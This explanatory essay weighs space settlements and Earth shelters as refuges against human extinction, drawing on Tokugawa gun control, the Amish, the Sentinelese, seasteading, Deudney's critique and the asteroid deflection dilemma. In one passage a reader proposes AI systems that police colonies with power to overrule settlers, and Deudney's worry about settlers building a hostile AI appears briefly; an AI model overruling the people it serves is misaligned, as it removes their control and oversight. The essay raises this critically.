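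Starting with the Moon makes the early years safer, because help from Earth is only days away. But the Moon has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need, while Mars has both in its atmosphere. So a city on the Moon might take less time to build than one on Mars but longer to become independent.

Neither the Moon nor Mars can be a lasting refuge unless people can have healthy children there, and nobody knows whether they can. Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent of Earth's, and on the Moon it is about 17 per cent. No one has conceived a child or given birth in space. All long missions have been in near-weightlessness, which weakens bones and muscles, and the longest stay on the Moon so far lasted about three days. In 2021 Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos aboard the International Space Station for four days, and some reached the stage at which they would normally attach to the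 womb. This is encouraging for the first days of pregnancy, but the experiment did not cover later pregnancy, birth or growing up.

Partial gravity may be enough for people to bear and raise children. If it is not, settlers could try living in a large rotating habitat during pregnancy and while their children grow, but they would then depend on another machine that must never fail for long. Breeding several generations of mice on the Moon would be a fairly cheap way to learn more before anyone relied on a city there to save humanity.

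### When a refuge makes the difference

Hanson asks which disasters would leave so few people that humanity's recovery would depend on a refuge. He begins with the death tolls of past wars. The chance that a war kills more than *s* people falls roughly as *s* to the power −0.41, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare. If this pattern holds for wars larger than any on record, which nobody can check, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars.

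How many people survive a war of that size depends on how much they differ in vulnerability. Suppose first that everyone is about equally vulnerable. Stronger disasters then kill more people, up to the point where everybody dies, but they hardly ever leave only a few hundred survivors. On Hanson's numbers, war would then have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. Preparing for the aftermath would be pointless, and the only remedy would be to prevent large wars.

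People may instead differ greatly in their chances of surviving, because some live far away or have better health or larger stores. In Hanson's formula for this case, a disaster of severity *S* striking a population *T* leaves T²/(S + T) people alive. If *S* equals *T*, half survive, and if *S* is 99 times *T*, 1 per cent do. The chance of fewer than 100 survivors is then only about 1 in 500,000 a year. But a disaster that kills almost everyone could leave slightly more or slightly fewer people than recovery requires, so a small refuge could determine whether humanity recovers. Halving the number of people needed for recovery, for example by storing genes, would make extinction about 25 per cent less likely.

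This result is awkward because refuges help in the case where the chance of extinction by war is about 0.02 per cent a century, but not in the case where it is nearly 10 per cent. Hanson answers that a refuge itself makes some people much safer than others. A shelter good enough to survive what kills everyone else would bring the worse case closer to the better one. This answer depends on the argument's first premise, that a shelter can be that good.

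Many terrible disasters would leave far more than a hundred people. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000. 80,000 Hours reports that Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from the collapse of civilisation, does not believe the usual accounts of how everyone would die, including starvation in a ten-year nuclear winter. If she is right, a refuge's few hundred people would add little to the survivors outside. The refuge might matter more if fighting and hunger then killed most of those survivors. Hanson assumes, as a guess, that in the worst disasters only one in fifty of those who survive the initial blow also survives the social collapse.

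### What the survivors would have to work with

A hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so Hanson expects the people in a refuge that size to go back to hunting and gathering, then to farming, and to return to industry only when there are enough of them. He would not fill the refuge with modern equipment, because the machines would soon break, and most books would be about things the people there could not do. He suggests staffing it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would rotate in from a protected region where they kept their skills fresh. He also proposes testing the idea by isolating people near a refuge for long periods.

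This goes against Baum and colleagues, who wanted libraries in their refuges. The better choice depends on how many people are left. A few hundred thousand survivors could use an engineering library within a lifetime, but a hundred could not. Even a hundred would benefit from knowing that germs cause disease and that boiling water kills germs.

Hanson thinks that once the survivors were farming and sharing what they learned, they could return to today's numbers and wealth within 20,000 years. Past farming populations doubled about every thousand years, and twenty doublings multiply a population by about a million. He considers the delay unimportant on a cosmic scale, but a society without modern technology would face natural hazards for 200 centuries. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of extinction over that period would be about 2 per cent. The risk would probably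 be higher in the early centuries, when a single drought could kill everyone.

All of this assumes a planet where people can find food and breathe the air. Mars has no simpler way of life to fall back on, so if the industry there failed, people would die when the air or the stores ran out. Survivors on Earth would also have what the dead left behind. Nick D and Rob S note that after a pandemic, people could leave a shelter and collect machines and perhaps some food, provided they sterilised what they took.

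Nick D and Rob S accept that a big enough asteroid strike or nuclear war could make Earth nearly as hostile as the rest of the solar system, and a shelter would then need much the same equipment as a Mars base. But after most such disasters, Earth would still have its oxygen, oceans and gravity, and the sky would clear in time. Settlers on Mars might well decide that the damaged Earth was the better place to rebuild. They would need working ships to get there, and those who grew up on Mars would have to live in gravity 2.6 times as strong as they were used to.

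## Communities and states that tried to live apart from a technology

The third premise of the escape argument is that people who survive a disaster in a refuge won't go on to cause the same disaster again. Nobody has run a refuge long enough to test this, but several societies have kept a technology out, or under tight control, for generations. They also had to deal with outsiders who accepted no such limits.

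### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known example is Japan, the subject of *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a historian's review of the book, summarises the story. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543, a noble bought them, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 one side in a battle could field 10,000 gunners. Perrin thought Japan then probably had more and better guns than any European nation. The Tokugawa family began to rule as shoguns (military governors of the whole country) in 1603. From then on, the Japanese gradually gave up guns and went back to swords, spears and bows for 250 years.

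In Perrin's account, the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, hated a weapon that let a quickly trained peasant kill a master swordsman. The first Tokugawa shogun, Ieyasu, put gun-making under his control and then ordered fewer and fewer guns. According to Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, another review from the time, Ieyasu kept paying the gunsmiths even if they made nothing. Perrin concluded that people can guide progress and even stop it. He hoped this might encourage efforts to control nuclear weapons, though he admitted the analogy was inexact.

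Historians of Japan have mostly rejected the book. Peter Lorge calls its view "simply wrong", according to lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarizes Japanese research showing that guns remained common, especially in villages, where farmers used them against boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain (a territory under its own lord) had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

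Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the Tokugawa period. From 1607 the government authorised gun-making at only one centre, Nagahama, whose smiths could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting it. But smiths also worked at Sakai, near Osaka, where output reached 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after Japan supposedly began to abandon them. Output there fell to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. The samurai also kept their guns, and turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

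Perrin was therefore wrong that guns disappeared. Japan still had well over 100,000 of them, too many to count as a minor error, although an essay published by the Nippon Foundation criticizes specialists for dismissing him over a few minor errors. The essay is more convincing when it says that the Japanese stopped developing firearms. They knew about the flintlock from 1643 but never adopted it, even though it was more reliable than their matchlocks. They also hardly ever shot at each other, which is more surprising given how many guns they had.

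Enomoto attributes this restraint to several arrangements that worked together. Courts and lords took over quarrels that villages had once fought out, and an order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot the other. Protesters fired guns only as signals, and a lord who shot at them risked losing his legitimacy. Villages also controlled their own guns from day to day. In one village, people thought a man was selfish, so they refused to let him keep his gun for another year and gave it to someone they considered more trustworthy.

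The main exception was a rebellion around Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637–38, in which both sides used guns and government forces killed most of an estimated 37,000 rebels and their relatives. A local lord then confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his successor returned them in 1639.

This account is more encouraging for the third premise than Perrin's version. The Japanese kept a dangerous technology for over two centuries and rarely used it to kill, because no group inside the country was preparing for war against another. But the shoguns went to great lengths to prevent such a war. They made each lord spend long periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave his wife and heir there as hostages. Guards at 53 road checkpoints looked for guns coming into the city and hostages escaping from it. From 1635 the shoguns also banned Japanese people from going abroad, on pain of death.

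The shoguns also closed the country to most foreigners. By 1639 they had expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders to Nagasaki, though Japan still traded with China, Korea and a few neighbouring peoples. This kept foreign guns out but did not stop other countries from building better ones. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into what is now Tokyo Bay and demanded a treaty. Prologue Magazine's *Treaty of Kanagawa* (2004) recounts that he moved closer to the capital as a show of force before leaving, and returned in March 1854 with nine ships. The Japanese then agreed to open two ports to American ships in need of supplies and to accept a consul.

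Aizawa Seishisai warned in 1825 that Japan could resist foreigners only by adopting their weapons, and Sakuma Shōzan reported in 1842 that Edo's coastal defences were poor. By the time the shogun's government tried to rearm, it lacked the money, so it had to let the domains arm themselves. Two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the forces that overthrew it in 1868.

Watt doubted that a long peace in a closed feudal country could show that people can control technology in general, and the way that peace ended supports him. Von Neumann thought a ban on a weapon had to hold everywhere, but the shoguns' controls applied only in Japan. Distance protected the country for some two centuries, until other countries had steamships and a reason to come.

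### How the Amish decide

The Amish are Christian communities in North America that grew out of a religious movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. They travel by horse and buggy, and most of them refuse electricity from the public grid. They want to avoid vanity, isolation and the break-up of families, rather than death. A car, for instance, would let people show off and leave their neighbours behind, whereas all buggies go at about 10 or 12 miles an hour, according to the website Peaceful Societies.

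The Amish have no central authority to rule on technology. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, usually decides for itself. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the Ordnung, their mostly unwritten rules about how to live. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that each baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and that the bishop can speed up or slow down a change but cannot decide alone.

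A district does most of its deciding between these meetings. Someone starts using a new device that the rules don't clearly cover, and the neighbours watch how it affects family and church life. They discuss it and look at what nearby districts are doing. After months or years, the district may accept the device, limit it or ask the person to give it up.

Telephones went through all of these stages. In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. They collectively disconnected them in 1910 because gossip over the lines had caused a series of quarrels. Telephones were still useful, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their telephones closer to their workshops.

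In the early 1990s Amish builders began carrying mobile phones to sites that had no landline. Many districts might have accepted the phones, but then they gained cameras, text messages and internet access, which people could use in private. Some districts chose a substitute, the "black-box phone", which Ems describes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. It is a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. It is too bulky for a pocket, it cannot send texts, and a whole building crew shares it, so everybody hears the conversation.

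Many of the rules limit ownership more than use. An Amish man may hire a neighbour to drive him but not own a car, because having to ask keeps him dependent on others. The rules are strictest in schools, looser in homes, and loosest on distant building sites.

The method has kept these communities together. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. They live in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but at the past year's growth rate of 2.5 per cent, doubling would take about 28 years.

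The same method would work badly for a technology that can kill everyone. A district can disconnect its telephones after a few years of quarrels, but nobody can take back an engineered pathogen that escapes during a trial. The Amish also tolerate a lot of rule-breaking. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as healthy flexibility rather than hypocrisy, and she may be right about telephones, but a single exception could be fatal with a pathogen.

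The Amish also depend on the society around them. In one settlement Ems studied, about 100 building crews left every day to work elsewhere. A furniture maker whose customers had started ordering online found a service that turned emails into faxes, because losing those customers would have put his business at risk. The Ordnung forbids joining the military, according to Elizabethtown College, so other Americans and Canadians defend the land the Amish farm. American law also accommodates them. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade.

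The Amish can do without weapons because they live in countries that have them and that respect their religion.

### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese live by hunting, gathering and fishing on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. Estimates of their population range from a few dozen to a few hundred. They drive most visitors away with bows and arrows, and they killed two fishermen in 2006 and the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018.

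Arrows would not stop a government, and they did not stop the British in 1880, when an officer named Maurice Portman took two adults and four children from the island to the colonial capital, Port Blair. All six fell ill and the adults died. Portman sent the children back with presents.

The islanders' isolation today depends on India, which governs the Andaman Islands. A 1956 regulation protects the land of the islands' tribes, and Indian law forbids anyone from coming within about five nautical miles of North Sentinel. Indian ships and aircraft patrol the area. For decades officials visited with coconuts and other gifts, but they stopped in the 1990s, partly because outsiders' diseases had done great harm to other Andaman peoples.

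The patrols do not stop everyone. Chau paid local fishermen to take him to the island, and in 2025 another American landed, left a can of cola on the beach and got away, though the police later arrested him. Either man could have brought an infection to which the islanders had no immunity.

No society satisfies the third premise more completely than the Sentinelese, who could not build a nuclear weapon or a pathogen if they wanted to. They do accept some things from outside, and have made arrowheads with iron from wrecked ships. India, which has nuclear weapons and a space programme, guards the island, and the Sentinelese have little say in that protection. A different government in Delhi could open the island, and the patrols would end if India collapsed in a war.

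### New countries at sea

Other people have tried to escape governments by building their own homes on the ocean. They already had the technology they wanted, but they too had to find out whether outsiders would leave them alone.

In his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He proposed escaping politics rather than winning elections, and thought this might be possible in cyberspace, in outer space or at sea. *‘Founder as Victim, Founder as God’* (Ibled, 2025) places him among a group of technology investors and writers who want to leave democracy and rebuild the state on the model of a start-up.

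Thiel had already helped fund the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded in 2008. Friedman hoped floating towns would compete for residents, who could detach their homes and move if they disliked the government. Thiel later left the institute's board, and in 2017 he told the *New York Times* that such towns weren't yet technically feasible.

Governments were at least as much of an obstacle. In January 2017 the institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia to explore a floating settlement in its waters. Many residents objected to what looked like a tax haven for rich foreigners, and in 2018 the government said the agreement had expired. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his partner Supranee Thepdet moved into a small floating house more than 12 nautical miles off Phuket, beyond Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai authorities accused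 them of threatening the country's sovereignty, a crime that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived and towed the house away.

Ocean Builders, a company behind that house, then bought the cruise ship *Pacific Dawn* in 2020, renamed it *Satoshi* and planned to anchor it off Panama as a floating community for cryptocurrency users. The company could not get the insurance it needed and sold the ship before anyone moved in. It has since built floating homes in Panama, where the owners live under Panamanian law.

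An earlier attempt ended similarly. In 1972 the American businessman Michael Oliver and his supporters piled sand on a reef in the South Pacific and declared the Republic of Minerva. Within months the King of Tonga sent an expedition to take it. Sealand, on a wartime fort off the English coast, has lasted since 1967, but no country recognises it. The fort has been in British territorial waters since 1987, but Britain has not thought it worth removing.

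The law of the sea makes independence very hard. A coastal state controls the building of artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and an artificial island has no territorial waters. Further out, no state may claim the sea, and a ship must normally fly a country's flag and follow that country's laws.

Outer space, Thiel's remaining frontier, has a similar legal problem. Ibled notes Musk's plan for a "self-governing" colony on Mars, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and forbids states to claim territory there. A Mars settlement could ignore the law more easily than a house off Phuket could, because no navy could tow it away. But any government able to stop launches could threaten the settlement while it needed supplies from Earth. Once it could supply itself, it would have escaped those governments, but it would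 also have to control its own technology without their help.

### Taking the technology along

The Sentinelese can live without industry, but a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would have to make its own machines, so its people would know much of the science they had hoped to leave behind.

This is less of a problem for some technologies, and energy may be the easiest to make safe. Settlers could use solar panels and batteries, although Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth and has dust storms that can last for months. If they chose nuclear reactors, they could bring uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb. But a settlement that had to enrich its own fuel would have the main capability needed to make one.

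Computing is harder to avoid. Simple controllers can run pumps and valves, and people kept spacecraft working long before modern AI. But a small settlement would be short of labour, and each task given to capable machines would save time and make the settlers more dependent on them. Settlers who refused advanced AI might therefore have to bring more people or accept a lower standard of living.

Biotechnology looks like the hardest technology to do without, because settlers would have to treat new infections and save crops from disease without outside help. Altering a microbe to make a medicine takes largely the same equipment and skills as making one more dangerous. But if a settlement banned such work, an ordinary blight in its greenhouses might starve everyone.

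A dangerous person also needs much less power to cause a catastrophe inside a sealed habitat than on Earth. Suppose that 1,000 settlers have access to something that could destroy the settlement, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. The settlement then has about a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed this way within a century. If strict rules cut the number with access to 50, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

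Rules of this kind would resemble Ieyasu's. The settlement could allow one laboratory and one chip factory, and decide who works there and what they may make. This might be fairly easy in a small town, which could hardly afford a second chip factory. But the 50 people with access would have enormous power over the other 950. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that they used it to set up a lasting dictatorship, the chance over a century would again be about 10 per cent. If everyone on Earth had died, a permanent dictatorship over the settlement would itself be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left outside it.

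The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that space settlements will tend towards tyranny because whoever controls the oxygen can threaten everyone's life. Safety rules would add to that power. A government that had to prevent secret experiments would have a good reason to search homes, read messages and restrict what people learn, and critics might struggle to show that it was exaggerating the danger.

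One reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests having AI systems watch every colony and destroy any dangerous technology they find. The reader accepts that this could turn into tyranny but thinks it might still be the best option. But settlers who had left Earth to escape AI would then rely on it to police them, and it would need the power to overrule them.

Rules also have to outlast the people who wrote them. The shoguns ordered the licensing of guns around Edo in 1661 and had to repeat the order in 1675, because local lords often only pretended to obey. The Amish maintain their rules by persuading each generation to join, but up to 15 per cent of their children choose not to. Those who leave can find a job and a home in the next town. People who rejected the rules of a Mars settlement would have to stay, so the settlement would need either to let them live by other rules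 in the same building or to force them to obey.

A settlement could lower the risk by dividing itself into several habitats with separate air, so that one disaster or dictator would not reach everyone. This would cost more and require more skilled people, and the habitats would have to trust one another not to break the rules.

A shelter on Earth has an easier task at first, because its occupants can wait out a disaster without a gene laboratory or a chip factory. The danger returns when their descendants rebuild industry. In Hanson's refuge of hunter-gatherers, that could be many thousands of years later, and by then everyone might have forgotten what went wrong.

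## Whether building refuges creates new dangers

The fourth premise of the escape argument is that building a refuge does not add dangers comparable to those it guards against. Critics dispute this for refuges in general, because people who think they have a way out may do less to prevent a disaster. They also dispute it for space settlements because of the risk of war. A shelter dug into a hillside can hardly harm anyone outside it, but much of the equipment of a Mars settlement could also serve as weapons. The settlement would need heavy rockets and powerful energy sources, and its people might eventually want to move asteroids.

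### Deudney's case against leaving Earth

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the fullest case against settling space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He begins with the record of spaceflight so far, in which he includes long-range nuclear missiles because they travel through space to reach their targets. He concludes that the harm from these missiles outweighs all the benefits of spaceflight to date. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, wonders what this is meant to prove. A country that gave up on Mars would still have its missiles, so their danger is weak evidence about how much danger a settlement would add.

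According to The Space Review, Deudney derives 12 propositions from geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, and uses them to predict what would happen in a settled solar system. Settlers would have to adapt their bodies and technology to places unlike Earth, and their values would also drift apart. He thinks the distances between settlements would prevent any common government, so they would compete for resources with no higher authority to settle disputes.

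Earth's strong gravity would put it at a disadvantage in such a conflict. Leaving Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, compared with 5 for Mars, so it takes about five times as much energy per kilogram. Gravity also accelerates a rock falling to Earth from far away to at least 11.2 kilometres per second. At that speed it carries about 15 times the energy of the same mass of TNT, so an attacker on Mars would not need explosives.

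Deudney also expects the settlements to make politics on Earth worse. Armed settlements would give an otherwise unrivaled world government an outside enemy to arm against and an excuse to repress its own people. Settlers might also build a hostile AI where nobody on Earth could stop them. He therefore thinks humanity should give up settling Mars and the asteroids for at least several centuries, but keep the satellites that monitor treaties and the environment.

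Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes these risks seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce them, starting with a stronger United Nations or a world space agency and ending in a federation of planets. Distance is less of an obstacle than Deudney suggests. A radio message travels between any two planets in hours, whereas a letter took weeks to cross the United States in 1787. Enforcement would be slower, since police sent to Mars would take months to arrive. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, also wants governance in place before settlement, although he calls settlement humanity's best bet for long-term survival. He doubts that the rules will come in time, because governments have made almost no progress on them in recent decades.

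Deudney's own remedy has a similar weakness. Fenwick points out that Deudney says little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. Like the bans that von Neumann rejected, a ban on settling space would have to bind everyone, including every country that can build large rockets.

### Whether distance would keep the peace

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall replies that distance would deprive settlements of the means and motives for war. Deudney had compared the future solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that a bomb able to obliterate an island doesn't matter if nobody can deliver it, and matters less if delivery takes long enough for the islanders to prepare.

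He notes that trade is supposed to make countries peaceful but also gives them something to fight about. One theory is that South American states have fought so few wars because barriers such as the Amazon make attacks difficult and leave neighbours with little to quarrel over. People on different planets might likewise find it hard to attack each other and have little to quarrel over.

His other example is Europe and the Americas, which were once too far apart to fight each other. Once Europeans had ships that could cross the Atlantic reliably, they conquered most of the Americas, much as steamships later ended Japan's seclusion. Deudney allows for this, since he expects the danger to grow as ships become faster relative to the distances. Rendall's argument works best for self-sufficient settlements in the outer solar system that want nothing from each other. An early Mars settlement would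 depend on Earth for supplies, and that kind of relationship produces disputes over prices, debts and independence.

But a war between planets would cause extinction only if it killed everyone on both sides. Fenwick doubts that the conflicts Deudney describes would usually do that, because the victors would survive. In the earlier example, a fragile second settlement cut the risk of extinction from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent per century. To cancel this gain, the settlement would have to add about a 1 in 30 chance per century of a disaster that killed everyone on both planets. People on Earth might still oppose the settlement, because it would expose them to a new kind of war but save other people rather than them.

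Rendall himself doesn't conclude that people should settle space. He accepts that trying to might create worse risks than those humanity already faces.

### Whether settlements would strike first

The philosopher Émile Torres, whose work on this drew on Deudney's book before it was published, concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that human annihilation could become more likely as people spread through space. In an article in the journal *Futures* that year, Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many species with different religions and politics, too far apart for any government to police. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the article's claim that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

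The title refers to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a common ruler can end up at war out of mutual fear alone. Suppose a settlement thinks there is a chance *p* that its neighbour will destroy it without warning. If it attacks first, it has a chance *q* of disarming the neighbour completely, and otherwise it is destroyed in the retaliation. A settlement that cares only about survival should then attack whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *q*. If a first strike works 99 times in 100, *p* only has to exceed 1 per cent, but if it works one time in five, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent. The neighbour can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

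The dispute therefore depends largely on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that defenders would have it by orders of magnitude. An attacking fleet would spend years between the stars with no supplies, while the defenders could watch it coming and concentrate their forces. He dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release, and would take tens of millions of years.

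He also doubts that anyone would have a reason to attack. The galaxy has billions of undefended stars, so plunder would be pointless, and a desperate defender could destroy whatever the attacker had come for. These arguments apply to an attacker who wants resources, but Hobbes's attacker wants safety and would gain it by destroying the neighbour. Ćirković replies that natural selection produced aggression, and that descendants who no longer reproduce biologically would leave it behind. This is speculative, and even peaceful beings might attack if they thought they would otherwise be destroyed.

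One reader of Rendall's essay sides with Torres, arguing that a laser beam gives no warning and so gives an advantage to whoever fires first. Another answers that a laser strong enough to cross such distances would need an enormous lens, which the targets could see being built. They could then attack it or build a small mirror to protect themselves.

Ćirković is most convincing about scale. Torres's argument applies most strongly to a galaxy full of civilisations that wait thousands of years for each other's messages, and least to Mars, where the delay is only minutes. Ćirković calls it naive to think a Mars colony is more likely than life on Earth to produce a new species and a deadly war. He adds that if diversity itself leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. The fear of endless interstellar war therefore adds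 little to Deudney's case if the refuge is a single Mars colony, but it matters more if that colony is the first step towards settling the galaxy.

### Turning asteroids away, or towards Earth

The idea of using an asteroid as a weapon predates concern about it. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Deudney says Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" in 1964. They imagined capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide and keeping it as a deterrent. It could destroy whole countries, and they thought it preferable to nuclear war because it would leave no fallout.

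Thirty years later, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro worked out the general problem, which became known as the deflection dilemma. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) describes how people might save the Earth from an asteroid with several nuclear explosions above its surface, none larger than 20 megatons. A single large blast could break the asteroid apart, so they would nudge it with smaller ones and measure its new orbit after each. The same method could push a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro calculate that about 60 megatons in total would be enough to make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070.

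Finding more asteroids would make misuse easier. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it. If they found all of the estimated 2,000, about 20 per century would come that close, or one every five years.

Sagan and Ostro then compare the risk of a natural impact with the risk that a deflection system is misused. An impact large enough to wreck civilisation happens about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. They say the probability of misuse is unknown but probably much higher. They base this judgement on the fact that Hitler and Stalin both came to rule powerful countries, and that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. Even a deflection system that stopped every natural impact of this size would increase the danger if it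 created more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of a deliberate or accidental one.

The case for building the system early has weakened since then, because the search for asteroids has gone well. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that astronomers have found well over 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide. Even if a tenth were still missing, the chance of one hitting Earth in the next century would be only about 1 in 50,000. Comets from the outer solar system add to the danger, but they come with only a few months' warning, which is too little for this method. The remaining case for deflection rests mostly on smaller objects, of which astronomers have found a much smaller share. An object more than 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, hits Earth about once in 30,000 years.

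Sagan proposed waiting to develop a way to deflect asteroids until a survey found a dangerous one, probably decades before it would strike. Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to build and test nuclear defences immediately, according to Morrison's *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller*. NASA has since tested a method without explosives. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 600 kilograms, into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's 12-hour orbit around a larger one by 32 minutes. Deudney had warned that success would demonstrate a destructive power far beyond that of nuclear weapons. That overstates what a small push to one asteroid proves, since aiming a large one at the Earth would take far more force.

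Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives the most detailed reply to Sagan. An asteroid is slow and visible, and its owner can use it only once. Even one moving as fast as the fastest known asteroids would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, and the dispute might have changed completely by then. The defender only has to make it miss, which is easier than making it hit. A terrorist who wanted to kill everyone would find a pathogen cheaper. Globus (2022), an engineer who favours space settlement, adds in his reply to Deudney that an attacker would often have to push the asteroid years or decades before impact, and that nuclear weapons are much easier to manoeuvre.

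These are good reasons for a government to prefer other weapons, but they matter less to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, who doesn't need a kilometre-wide asteroid to hit a particular city. Sagan and Ostro also thought that aiming an asteroid at the Earth would be harder than aiming it away, but not by orders of magnitude. A defender would also have to notice that the asteroid's orbit had changed, and the astronomer Caleb Scharf warns in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* that surveys look for new objects and do not routinely check the 30,000 or so already catalogued. He also describes how a well-meant deflection could fall short and move the point of impact from one country to another.

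Founders Pledge accepts that the danger may rise once people live elsewhere in the solar system. Miners might then move asteroids routinely, and an attacker on Mars would not suffer the effects on Earth's climate. For the near term, Deudney proposes that only a consortium of leading states, staffed by their armed forces, should be allowed to map and move asteroids, with private companies excluded. He accepts that if the consortium broke up, several states would be left with the capability. A shelter on Earth raises none of these problems, which is another advantage over a settlement on Mars.

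### The shelter debate of 1961

Shelters on Earth raised a different fear during the Cold War. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, mainly to find, mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. In September, *Life* magazine printed plans for home shelters and a letter from Kennedy, and claimed that 97 out of 100 people could be saved.

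Critics said shelters would make nuclear war more likely. In an open letter to Kennedy that November, professors from universities around Boston argued that people who believed they could survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one.

Critics also objected to shelters on strategic grounds. Deterrence held because each side knew the other could destroy its cities in return. If shelters protected most Americans, the Soviet government might suspect that the United States was preparing to attack first, and might build more missiles or fire sooner in a crisis. The strategist Herman Kahn agreed that civil defence would affect deterrence but thought this was an advantage, because American threats to defend Europe would be more believable if the United States could survive carrying them out.

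In the 1970s, American hawks cited Soviet shelters as evidence that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. The Central Intelligence Agency examined the Soviet programme in 1978 and did not believe it would lead Soviet leaders to take greater risks of nuclear attack. The shelters may therefore have alarmed some Americans without making Soviet leaders more reckless.

Few American families built a shelter, and Congress soon lost interest in paying for a larger programme. In Switzerland, by contrast, a 1963 law led to shelters in most new homes, and the country now has around nine million places, enough for all its residents. This did not upset the nuclear balance because Switzerland is neutral and has no nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake its shelters for preparations to attack. The strategic objection therefore applies to shelters in countries that could start a nuclear war. It hardly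 applies to a small refuge in any country, because saving a few hundred people would not make a nuclear exchange acceptable to a government that would lose its cities.

### Whether a way out weakens prevention

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. Refuges could create moral hazard if governments, companies or voters work less hard to prevent a catastrophe because they believe some people will survive it.

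Complacency would have to raise the chance of a catastrophe by a fairly large amount before a good refuge increased the risk of extinction. Suppose a catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and a refuge would save the species in one case out of five. The refuge lowers the risk of extinction to 8 per cent, and complacency cancels that gain only if it raises the chance of the catastrophe to 12.5 per cent. But a much smaller rise would matter to the people outside. If the chance rose from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the expected number of deaths in a world of eight billion would rise by eight million, while the refuge might hold a few hundred people.

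Nobody seems to have measured whether refuges have this effect. In a 1963 paper in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues compared people involved in building shelters with people active in peace groups. This comparison can't show that owning a shelter changes anyone's mind, because people with different views of war chose different responses to it.

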